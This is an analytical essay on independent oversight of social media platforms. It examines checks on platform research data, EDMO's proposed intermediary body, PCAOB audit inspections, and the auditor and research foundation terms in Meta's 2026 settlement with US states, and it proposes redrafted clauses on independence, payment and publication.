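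| Look for test accounts, and for volunteers who have downloaded their own records | Missing or altered individual records |
| Watch platform staff draw a fresh random sample from the original records | Faults in the way the platform built the dataset |
| Ask for a log of everything deleted since the data were collected | Harmful posts that have dropped out of the sample |
| Number each version of the data and record who received it | Studies that someone must rerun after a correction |

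The list of filters matters even when nobody has made a mistake. Allen and colleagues had already shown that leaving out links with fewer than 100 public shares could greatly change even basic statistics. After Facebook's announcement, they obtained the corrected data and repeated their analysis. Facebook's staff also repeated the analysis, and the two sets of results matched.

The assessor can check a dataset for missing accounts by looking for volunteers' records, but only if the dataset contains individual accounts. If half of all accounts are missing at random, ten volunteers give a 99.9% chance of finding at least one missing account. If only 1% are missing, the assessor needs about 300 volunteers for a 95% chance. The missing 1% could be the heaviest users, so the assessor should deliberately recruit some heavy users.

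### The proposed European intermediary body

Few research teams have the time to do all this for every dataset, so it would make sense for one organisation to do it for everyone. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network that studies disinformation, began designing such an organisation in May 2023. Its working group had 16 members, including one each from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, according to EDMO's announcement. The others came mainly from universities, research institutes and civil society groups.

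EDMO's *Core Tasks and Principles for an Independent Intermediary Body* gives the proposed body six tasks:

- Vet researchers and their plans, and accredit universities and other organisations to do the same.
- Review platforms' codebooks, which explain what each data field means, and possibly audit the data themselves.
- Bring researchers together to recommend which data platforms should release first.
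- Mediate disputes, including researchers' appeals against platforms' decisions and platforms' complaints about researchers.
- Run a code of conduct on data protection and make sure that someone monitors compliance.
- Advise regulators, who would still make the legal decisions.

Accrediting universities is a good idea because it would prevent the body from becoming a bottleneck. The codebook reviews would help make up for the superficial data catalogues that platforms publish under the DSA.

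The working group wanted trustees to serve the general public rather than a region or interest group. The bylaws would provide for independent review of trustees and staff, with sanctions if needed. The body would publish key financial documents and record the reasons for its decisions.

The group's main funding principle was that contributors and clients must not gain control of the body. It also wanted the body to be financially sustainable, but it did not say who would pay or how many seats platforms would have, which are the hardest questions. Several platforms had promised under the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation to help develop and fund a third-party body. If their money were voluntary, they could withdraw it after a decision they disliked.

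The working group said its final report would cover governance and financing. There was no public sign of that report by late 2026, and nobody appears to have founded the body.

A pilot that began in October 2023 tested part of the idea. One scholar acted as the intermediary and asked outside experts to review the data protection, ethics and scientific merit of researchers' applications, according to EDMO (2024). Regulators from Ireland and the Netherlands took part, as did data protection authorities from those countries and France. One recommendation was to let researchers update their applications, according to EDMO's summary of the pilot.

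For now, national regulators vet researchers. They also set the technical, legal and organisational terms of access, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. EDMO Ireland had asked the Commission to set up a transparent body of independent experts to advise on research. A team that receives data under the DSA may not have been checked by any outside expert.

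### How the United States inspects auditors

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost the public's trust. The PCAOB inspects audit firms annually if they have more than 100 listed clients, and most others at least once every three years.

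According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors choose which audits to examine, and the audit firm cannot influence the choice. They read the auditors' working papers and interview the team. If they suspect a fault, they discuss it with the firm and may look at more documents. If they are still concerned, they describe the fault on a written comment form, and the firm can reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the fault in its report.

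The most serious category, Part I.A, covers audits in which the firm had too little evidence to support its opinion, though the client's accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors see the auditor's records and the client's public filings but have no direct access to the client's books. An overseer of platform assessors can do better by giving a back-check team access to the platform's data.

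Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025*, give the share of inspected audits with Part I.A faults at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

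Other auditors have done worse than the Big Four. Inspectors found problems in 39% of all the audits they examined in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025), and in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). These rates suggest that professional standards alone do not ensure adequate work, even among firms that expect inspections.

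Inspectors mostly pick risky audits, so their results do not show how common faults are across all audits. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covered 64 audits. Inspectors chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a specialist team chose the other four. All three audits found to be faulty were among the 48 chosen for risk. The clean result for the random group is only weak evidence that faults are rare, since a firm with faults in 10% of its audits would still have a 28% chance of passing 12 random inspections. An overseer of platform assessors should select some work for risk and some at random, report the two sets of results separately, and include enough random checks to estimate the overall rate of faults.

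### Better audits or softer inspections

The combined rate for the Big Four fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), Kramer calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and that random variation had a 1 in 14,000 chance of producing the fall.

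That calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient. The PCAOB also warns that it examines a different mix of audits each year, so results may not be comparable. At Deloitte, at least, it selected the same number of audits for risk, and the same number at random, in both years.

Kramer thinks the board may have removed faults that its staff had found, partly because of the reports' dates. The PCAOB dated all four firms' previous reports 26 February 2025, but dated the next set between 21 May and 22 July 2026, and EY's was the last. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft, and the board can change it. Kramer also asks whether the board's chair and the chair's chief of staff, who both used to work at EY, stepped aside from decisions about the firm.

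Kramer admits that this is speculation, because drafts and challenges are secret by law. There is also evidence of real improvement. Preliminary findings in 2025 already suggested it, before the new chair took office in February 2026. BDO and Grant Thornton improved too, so favouritism towards the Big Four would not explain the whole pattern.

The PCAOB's political position makes the suspicion harder to dismiss. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has since replaced four of the PCAOB's five board members. For 2026, the board cut its budget by 9% to $362.1 million and its members' pay by about half, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). In May 2026 it was considering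 deep cuts to its inspection staff, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Going Concern's *Friday Footnotes* (2026).

Enforcement has also weakened. The PCAOB's financial penalties fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). In August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close the office that represents investors within the organisation (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

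The board is also changing its rules on quality control. A June proposal would have ended the requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In September the board voted to ease the quality-control standard, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*.

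The PCAOB also plans to concentrate on firms' quality-control systems. Logothetis said in *Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at Forum for Auditors of Small Businesses* that reviews of individual audits would serve as "validation, rather than the core" of an inspection. This could help inspectors find the cause of repeated faults. But auditors who reviewed platforms' procedures under the DSA often learned little about what the platforms did in practice, and inspectors could have the same problem with audit firms. The PCAOB says it is taking advice on the redesign from a council of outsiders with a stake in inspections.

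Members of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, serve staggered terms, as JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes, but these did not protect the board because the SEC can replace members before their terms end. The Supreme Court struck down the members' protection against removal without good cause in 2010, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. Daniel Goelzer, a founding member of the board, said in Thomson Reuters' *SEC chair Atkins seeks new PCAOB candidates* that both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration carried out the same sort of "housecleaning".

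### What to publish and when

The PCAOB keeps criticism of a firm's quality-control system secret for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then. It released one such criticism in March (PCAOB, 2026). The delay gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, and they may be more open with inspectors if their admissions will not appear in the press. But a firm's clients may rely on its audits for a year without knowing about the problem, and if the firm does fix it, the public never finds out.

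A year would be too long to wait before disclosing a fault that exposes children to self-harm content. An assessment body could delay publishing technical details that would help people evade a safeguard, but it should disclose the danger at once. It should never publish individual users' records or the names of people who complain in confidence.

Secrecy about drafts is harder to defend. If the PCAOB published each draft finding it dropped, with the firm's objection and its own reason for dropping the finding, readers could judge whether it had corrected a mistake or done the firm a favour. Some dropped findings would be wrong and could unfairly damage a firm, so the body should publish those with the evidence that disproved them.

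### Rules for the platform's comments

The PCAOB's comment forms are a useful model for letting a platform correct a report without controlling it. These draft rules add deadlines and make the exchange public:

The assessor chooses the questions, measures and methods. The platform must explain its data and may suggest questions, but only in writing or in recorded meetings. Once the assessor sends a draft report, the platform has 15 working days to point out factual errors and personal data, and may not ask the assessor for any other change. If it misses the deadline, the assessor goes ahead without its comments. The assessor answers each comment within five working days, and if the platform disputes an answer, a referee decides within ten working days. The body appoints the referee before the work starts, from people with no ties to the platform or the assessor. The referee may order the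 assessor to correct a fact or remove personal data, but may not rewrite a conclusion. A platform that wants to withhold a trade secret or security detail must ask the referee within the same 15 working days. The referee may remove the detail or delay its publication for up to 90 days, and the assessor must state in the report that something is missing and why. The assessor publishes the report within 35 working days of sending the draft, with the platform's comments, the answers and a list of every change, minus any personal data or withheld details.

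If a draft states that 4.1 million teenagers had a time limit switched on and the platform's records show 4.3 million, the assessor should correct the factual error. If a quotation would let classmates identify a 15-year-old, the assessor should remove it. But if the platform objects that a four-week study cannot support the conclusion, that is an argument about interpretation, which the platform can publish under its own name on the day the report comes out.

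If a corrected fact undermines a conclusion, the assessor should decide whether to revise the conclusion. The list of changes will let readers see the correction and any revision.

Under Rule 1, a platform can still influence an assessor by providing some data quickly and other data slowly. The body should publish a log of the dates of each request and reply. A platform that answers questions about a feature's benefits in a week but takes four months to answer questions about its harms would then have to explain the difference.

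### Keeping the overseer from silencing the assessor

An overseer with the power to improve a report can also weaken it. A board might send a draft back for more analysis until the minister who wanted it delayed has left office, or choose hostile reviewers and then cite their criticism as a reason not to publish. The assessor therefore needs protection from the body as well as the platform:

> Rule 6. The body may publish criticism of a report but may not change or suppress the report. If a back-check contradicts the main result, the referee may delay publication once, for up to 60 days.

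To enforce this, the assessor could deposit each draft with an independent archive, such as a university library, which would release the final version on a fixed date unless the referee had ordered a delay. The people who hear complaints and appeals against removal should not also appoint assessors or control their budget.

An assessor that nobody can stop from publishing may release a careless report that unfairly damages a company or frightens parents. Publishing the external reviews and back-check with the report reduces that danger, though many people will read only the headline. The risk is worth taking for a body that answers to politicians or depends on platforms' money, because readers can challenge a report only if they can see it.

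Oversight also takes time. Suppose experts need three weeks to review an analysis plan, eight for a back-check and six for a final review, and the platform needs seven to comment. Done one after another, these steps add 24 weeks to a project. Running the back-check and final review at the same time cuts this to 18 weeks, but the platform may still have changed the product by then.

A study of whether a ranking system harms teenagers justifies the full process because designing the study involves many disputed choices. A yearly check that a time limit is switched on does not need a new external review each time if the assessor uses a method that reviewers have already approved. The yearly check still needs a back-check and a new look at the data, since the platform may have changed how it collects the data.

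## A worked example from Meta's 2026 settlement

In August 2026 Meta settled a lawsuit in which US states accused it of building addictive features into apps that children use. The agreement provides for an independent auditor, and Meta announced a research foundation alongside it. The auditor will see more of Meta's data than most outsiders have. But under the agreement, Meta pays for the auditor's work, the full reports stay confidential, and there are few rules about which ties to Meta would disqualify a candidate.

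The states filed the case in 2023, and the trial began in federal court in California on 18 August, IAPP reported. Live Science's *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough* says that 29 attorneys general were seeking roughly $200 billion and that the case ended in the trial's second week. More than 50 attorneys general joined the settlement. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*, a judge entered it on 26 August as a consent judgment, which a court can enforce like any other order.

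Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years, while OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) uses California's lower figure. About $5.3 billion of Meta's total depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and paying matching sums.

Under-18s will get a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission. The apps will block them by default between midnight and 6am and mute most notifications during school hours. Most of these terms last ten years. The auditor will work for five years and write five reports, so the states will have to find violations themselves for the remaining five years.

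### What the auditor will examine

Section III of the agreement, headed "Accountability", requires the auditor to evaluate how Meta implements the terms. This is a compliance check, and an auditor could do much of it well. The auditor could open test accounts for a fictional 14-year-old, spend 70 minutes on Facebook and 50 on Instagram, and see whether both apps then lock. It could also sample teenagers who have switched the limit off and look for evidence that whoever gave permission was an adult.

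Age checks are harder to audit. Meta has promised to find teenagers who signed up with an adult birth date, and the judgment sets numerical limits for the accuracy of its age checks, according to ComplexDiscovery. Suppose 1,000 teenagers use Instagram and Meta's software identifies 850 of them. An auditor who samples only accounts Meta labelled as belonging to teenagers may find that the time limit works on every one, even though 15% of teenagers have no limit. To find the other 150, the auditor has to recruit teenagers whose ages it has confirmed separately, perhaps through schools, and check how Meta has classified them.

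Some of the terms also depend on Meta's own definitions, which Live Science criticises. In its summary of the deal, Meta promises to keep teenagers away from accounts "we consider age-inappropriate" and to restrict "potentially suspicious adults". Meta could keep this second promise without protecting many children if its definition of a suspicious adult covers very few people. The EU's auditors faced the same problem when they accepted Facebook's definition of a "frequent" offender. The settlement's auditor should at least report how many adults each definition covers, and how many more a broader one would cover.

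The Oklahoma Attorney General told the public that the auditor and the states would regularly assess the "implementation and efficacy" of the new features, but Section III assigns the auditor only implementation. A report that the night-time block works on 99% of accounts would not show parents whether anyone sleeps longer. Meta argues that teenagers who are restricted on one app move to another, so a study of efficacy would also need data from TikTok and YouTube, which this agreement can't supply.

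The audit also excludes the settlement's ban on misleading claims about Meta's safety features. If Meta advertised that 95% of teenagers keep the time limit on and its records showed 80%, the auditor would have no duty to compare the two figures. An auditor who noticed the difference while testing the limit could probably still raise it with the states. The omission is odd because the auditor will have the access needed to verify such claims, and most other people won't.

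### How Meta and the states choose the auditor

Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices, drawn from both political parties, choose the auditor together. They have 60 days to agree on a "mutually approved qualified, independent third-party auditor", in the words of the agreement quoted by Tech Policy Press. If the 60 days started with the judgment and nobody extended them, they ended in late October. The August announcements came before the two sides had to choose anyone. A reader who wants to judge the choice can ask the committee for the auditor's name, its contract and a list of its other work for Meta.

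Meta has to approve the choice of auditor, so Live Science goes too far when it welcomes the auditor as the first examiner of Meta's product design chosen by someone other than the company. The arrangement is still a real improvement on the EU's system, in which Meta picks its own auditor.

Under a shared veto, the states can reject a firm with a reputation for leniency, and Meta can reject a university team that has published critical research. The remaining candidates are likely to be large accountancies that have offended neither side. They can check compliance, but they may have little experience with recommender systems.

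A veto can also cause delay, which hurts the states more than it hurts Meta, because nobody tests the new features from inside until an auditor is appointed. A deadline for choosing the auditor needs a tie-break in case the two sides still disagree. For example, each side could name three candidates who meet the conflict rules and strike one from the other side's list, and the judge could then draw the auditor at random from the remaining four.

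The states aren't neutral either. The attorneys general negotiated the deal and have publicly praised it. Oklahoma's attorney general called the changes more significant and comprehensive than any court had previously ordered. A report that Meta had complied would make the deal look like a success, while a report of serious violations could help an attorney general who wanted to bring another case against the company. These interests conflict, and a committee with members from both parties is harder for any one politician to control. Still, the committee members who pick the auditor should declare their interests as the candidates do.

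Section III requires the auditor to be independent but sets no look-back period, cooling-off period or ban on other business with Meta. EY, which audited Facebook and Instagram under the Digital Services Act, could therefore apply while Meta was still paying it for that work, and a consultancy that advises Meta on advertising could apply too.

The prospect of selling Meta other services matters more here than the hope of reappointment. An auditor appointed for five years has less reason to worry about next year's contract than one hired annually, but it may still want other work from Meta. In a hypothetical example, a firm hopes to win $30 million of consulting work, and a mild report raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Leniency is then worth an expected $6 million to the firm. If the firm has a 5% chance of being caught and would lose $10 million, the expected cost of leniency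 is $500,000.

### Payment at market rates

Meta pays the auditor at market rates and can challenge the costs. The market-rate term is presumably meant to stop Meta from underpaying and the auditor from overcharging. But a market rate is a poor guide if most customers want a cheap or lenient audit, as many factories in Gujarat did. Platforms choose and pay for most of the audits that would set the market rate here.

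It would be safer to estimate the cost of the work before setting the fee. If the auditor needs 300 test accounts and a team of eight for six months, the fee should cover both, regardless of what another platform paid for a smaller audit.

Meta has a legitimate interest in challenging an inflated bill, but it might challenge the costs of the tests it likes least. Suppose an auditor finds that the time limit fails on some older phones and wants to spend another $400,000 to find out how many teenagers this affects. A dispute over the money could last until the report is due, and the report would then describe a possible fault without an estimate of how many teenagers it affects.

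An itemised bill can also reveal what the auditor is testing. The auditor's plan can change during the audit, and if Meta sees a charge for 40 test accounts on a particular model of phone, it can make sure that the time limit works on that model. Someone other than Meta should therefore review the detailed costs.

### Access to data and people

The auditor's access is the best part of the agreement. Tech Policy Press quotes terms that give the auditor access to Meta's personnel, systems, and both raw and aggregated data. With raw data, the auditor can recalculate Meta's figures and look for groups that a total might leave out, such as teenagers with several accounts.

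The auditor can take concerns straight to the attorneys general, a right that the California Attorney General listed among the deal's main protections. An EU auditor who suspects that a platform is hiding something mostly has to note that suspicion in the audit report. The settlement's auditor could, for example, tell the states in March about a problem that Meta might otherwise keep disputing until the report comes out in December.

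Section III also protects Meta employees who talk to the auditor. They may need that protection. According to documents released in October, Meta researchers believed the company's lawyers were blocking or reshaping a study of young users. An engineer who knows that a safety feature fails on shared devices can save the auditor weeks of work. The protection will help only if employees know about it and can reach the auditor without going through Meta's lawyers. The auditor could give them a contact address that Meta does not run.

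Swift (2026) reported that Meta whistleblowers and others regarded the auditor as a key element of the settlement, although none thought it perfect. Swift added that New Mexico could not get comparable enforcement terms in the court order it won against Meta earlier in August. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, nevertheless called the multistate deal weaker than his state's, according to Fortune (2026). Both views could be right if the multistate deal has weaker rules but a better way of checking compliance.

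More access also increases the risk to privacy. In *EFF Statement on Meta Settlement*, Greene (2026), of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects that the deal as a whole writes Meta's surveillance of users into law and exposes them to data breaches and government requests for their data. An auditor that copied teenagers' records onto its own computers would add to that risk. The auditor can avoid most of this added risk by working on the records inside Meta's systems and taking away only results, as long as it writes its own code and keeps a log that Meta can't edit.

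According to ComplexDiscovery, the states also gave up child-privacy claims over the data Meta's software needs to identify users under 13. The judgment limits how long Meta may keep some data. Somebody should check that Meta complies, and the auditor is the obvious choice.

### Draft reports and public summaries

The auditor sends each draft to Meta for comment. The full report is confidential, and the public gets a summary. If the auditor finds a failure, the agreement provides for a corrective plan.

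Because the process is confidential, outsiders won't be able to see whether Meta's comments corrected a fact or softened a conclusion. Individuals and school districts are still suing Meta, and the settlement leaves their claims intact, Tech Policy Press reported. A sentence such as "Meta knew that the limit did not work for 200,000 teenagers" could embarrass the company and help the plaintiffs in court, so Meta's lawyers will read every draft with those cases in mind.

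A summary can be accurate and still hide the most important result. Suppose the auditor tests 40 terms and Meta passes 36. The summary could give Meta's compliance rate as 90%. But if the four failures included the age checks, hundreds of thousands of teenagers might have none of the protections in the other 36. Critics found the weaknesses in the EU's audits by reading the published reports, but nobody outside the settlement will be able to examine its auditor's methods that way.

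Live Science similarly criticizes the deal's lack of detailed public disclosure. Some secrecy is reasonable, for example about how Meta detects false birth dates. The states may also have accepted confidential reports in return for access to raw data. But most of a compliance report would be test results that Meta has no good reason to keep secret.

### The research foundation

IAPP quotes Meta as saying that the settlement would "establish an independent social media research foundation" and that the company would "share consented user data" with it for research on teenagers' well-being. Such a foundation could answer the questions about effects that the audit leaves out.

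That description comes from Meta and leaves the foundation's legal basis uncertain. If the consent judgment requires Meta to set up the foundation and supply it with data, the states can ask the court to enforce that duty. If the commitment appears only in Meta's announcement, the company could delay, shrink or drop the foundation. Anyone invited to join the board should ask which clause of the judgment they can rely on.

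The description also leaves out who will appoint the board, how much money the foundation will have, who will choose the studies and whether researchers can publish without Meta's approval. None of this can be inferred from the word "independent". Meta could appoint a board of respected scientists and still control the foundation by deciding each year how much to give it.

An earlier project gives some idea of what Meta might offer, although nothing shows that the foundation will copy it. Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue* describes its pilot with the Center for Open Science, in which families agreed to share their teenagers' Instagram data. Meta promised not to select the researchers or comment on their questions. Reviewers judged each study's plan before the results existed, and researchers worked on the data in a secure system run by a French data centre.

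The foundation should adopt those rules. But Meta barred questions about which posts teenagers saw, and it handled withdrawals. According to the Center for Open Science, parents who wanted to withdraw had to email Meta, which confirmed their identity and deleted the study data within 30 days. Meta has to know whose data to send, but the foundation could receive the withdrawals itself and then notify Meta. That would give the foundation a record of who left and when, which researchers need to check whether the families of troubled teenagers leave more often.

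Asking for consent protects families, but it can distort the results even if nobody withdraws. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 teenagers use Instagram compulsively. If 5% of their families agree to share data and 20% of the other families do, the sample will contain five compulsive users and 180 other teenagers. Researchers would find compulsive use in fewer than 3% of the sample, when the true rate among all 1,000 is 10%.

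Meta could help correct this by publishing totals for all teenagers, such as how many spend more than four hours a day on the app at each age. Researchers could then give more weight to the heavy users in their sample. Weighting works only for traits that the totals cover, and five heavy users are too few to represent a hundred. The foundation would also have to recruit heavy users deliberately and pay families for the time spent on surveys.

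The auditor can see the records of teenagers who did not consent, so it could check the foundation's data by comparing those teenagers with the ones who did. It would publish the differences without releasing anyone's records. The audit covers only how Meta implements the agreement, so the states and Meta would have to add this task.

If Meta's foundation proves weak, the states could pay for research themselves. Their guaranteed share of the settlement is about $12.7 billion, an average of $1.27 billion a year, and Meta says they can use the money for youth online safety among other priorities. Half of one per cent of that share would provide more than $6 million a year, enough for three or four studies of the size budgeted in the levy example. The states would need a separate committee to choose the researchers, because the attorneys general have a stake in showing that the deal worked.

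### Scoring the auditor and the foundation

The first five rows of this table cover the decisions any assessment body has to make, and the last three cover the main conflict-of-interest rules. A score of 2 means the terms give the assessor enough protection from Meta, 1 means some, and 0 means little or none. "Unknown" means Meta's description of the foundation does not settle the point.

| Test | Auditor | Score | Research foundation | Score |
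|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor? | Meta and a bipartisan committee of states, by agreement | 1 | No selection method given | Unknown |
| Who pays? | Meta, at market rates, with a right to challenge costs | 0 | No budget or funder given | Unknown |
| Who sets the questions? | The agreement, which limits the audit to implementation and leaves out misleading claims | 1 | The subject is teenagers' well-being; no rule on who chooses the studies | Unknown |
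| Who supplies the data? | Meta, but the auditor can inspect systems and raw data and talk to staff | 2 | Meta, for users who consent | 1 |
| Who may publish? | The public gets summaries; full reports are confidential | 1 | No right to publish given | Unknown |
| Is there a look-back period? | None in Section III | 0 | None given | Unknown |
| Is there a cooling-off period? | None in Section III | 0 | None given | Unknown |
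| Is other business with Meta banned? | No ban in Section III | 0 | None given | Unknown |

Adding up the scores would be misleading because the rows are not equally important. An auditor with full access may still do honest work without conflict rules, but even perfect rules can't make up for having no data. The states obtained access, which was the hardest thing to get. Most of what is missing would have been easy for Meta to concede.

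The first two clauses to redraft are those on payment and conflicts of interest, which both scored zero. Publication scored higher, but it comes next because parents and researchers have no other way to judge the auditor's work. The limit on the auditor's questions is also a serious weakness. The states could partly fix this by adding one sentence requiring the auditor to verify any figure Meta publishes about its safety features. A research team should handle studies of effects.

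### Three redrafted clauses

Now that the judge has entered the judgment, changing it would require the court's involvement. Without waiting for that, the states can refuse to approve any auditor whose contract lacks the terms they want. If the auditor already has a contract, the states can ask to amend it or include the terms in the contract that replaces it.

> **Independence.** The auditor and its affiliates must have received no money or in-kind support from Meta in the 36 months before appointment. Until 24 months after the final report, they may accept nothing from Meta except fees for this audit. The same rules apply to each member of the audit team. Each candidate must publish its interests, and Meta must give the State Committee a list of everything it has paid or given the candidate. If fewer than three qualified candidates remain, the committee may shorten the 36-month period to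 12 months, but must publish its reasons.

EY would be ineligible because of its audits under the Digital Services Act. That would exclude the people who know Meta's systems best, but the new auditor could interview them and read their published reports.

The clause is expensive for firms that do a lot of business with Meta. A firm that earns $4 million a year from Meta would give up about $28 million over the five years of the audit and the two years after it, so it would probably not apply. A small engineering firm that has never worked for Meta would lose nothing. The clause's last sentence makes an exception because few firms can do this work, and a rule that excluded all of them would leave the states with no auditor.

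> **Payment.** Before each audit, the auditor must estimate the cost of its work plan. A court-appointed referee with no ties to Meta or the auditor must approve a budget within 15 working days. Meta must deposit the whole amount, plus 20% for extra tests, before work starts. Only the referee may see the detailed plan before testing ends. Meta may challenge a cost before the referee, but in the meantime the work continues and the auditor is paid from the deposit. The auditor may change the plan but must list and explain every change in the report.

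If the approved budget is $3 million, Meta deposits $3.6 million. If the auditor finds a fault on older phones, it can spend $400,000 on more tests without asking Meta for the money. Meta gets back whatever remains and can recover any cost the referee later finds unreasonable. The auditor still depends on Meta's money, but Meta can't stop a test by disputing a bill.

Keeping the plan from Meta makes it harder for the company to show that a test is wasteful. The referee has to judge that without Meta's input, and may need a technical adviser. Once testing ends, Meta can see everything and dispute the cost.

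> **Publication.** The auditor must send each draft to Meta and the State Committee on the same day. Within 15 working days, either may ask for corrections of fact or for the removal of personal data, trade secrets or security details. The referee decides any dispute but may not change a conclusion. The auditor must publish the full report within 35 working days of sending the draft, with all comments and a list of changes, minus anything the referee has removed. The auditor writes the summary, which must give the result for every term tested and the number of teenagers affected by each failure.

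This clause places the same limits on the states as on Meta, because an attorney general might also want a stronger or weaker conclusion. It would replace the misleading summary in the earlier example with a list of 36 passes and four failures, including the age checks, and an estimate of how many teenagers those checks missed.

Meta would probably resist this clause more than the other two, because the people still suing it could use a published report in court. The states could offer to delay publishing a failure for 60 days if Meta fixes it in that time and the auditor confirms the fix. They should not offer the delay for a failure that is endangering children, such as one that lets strange adults message them.
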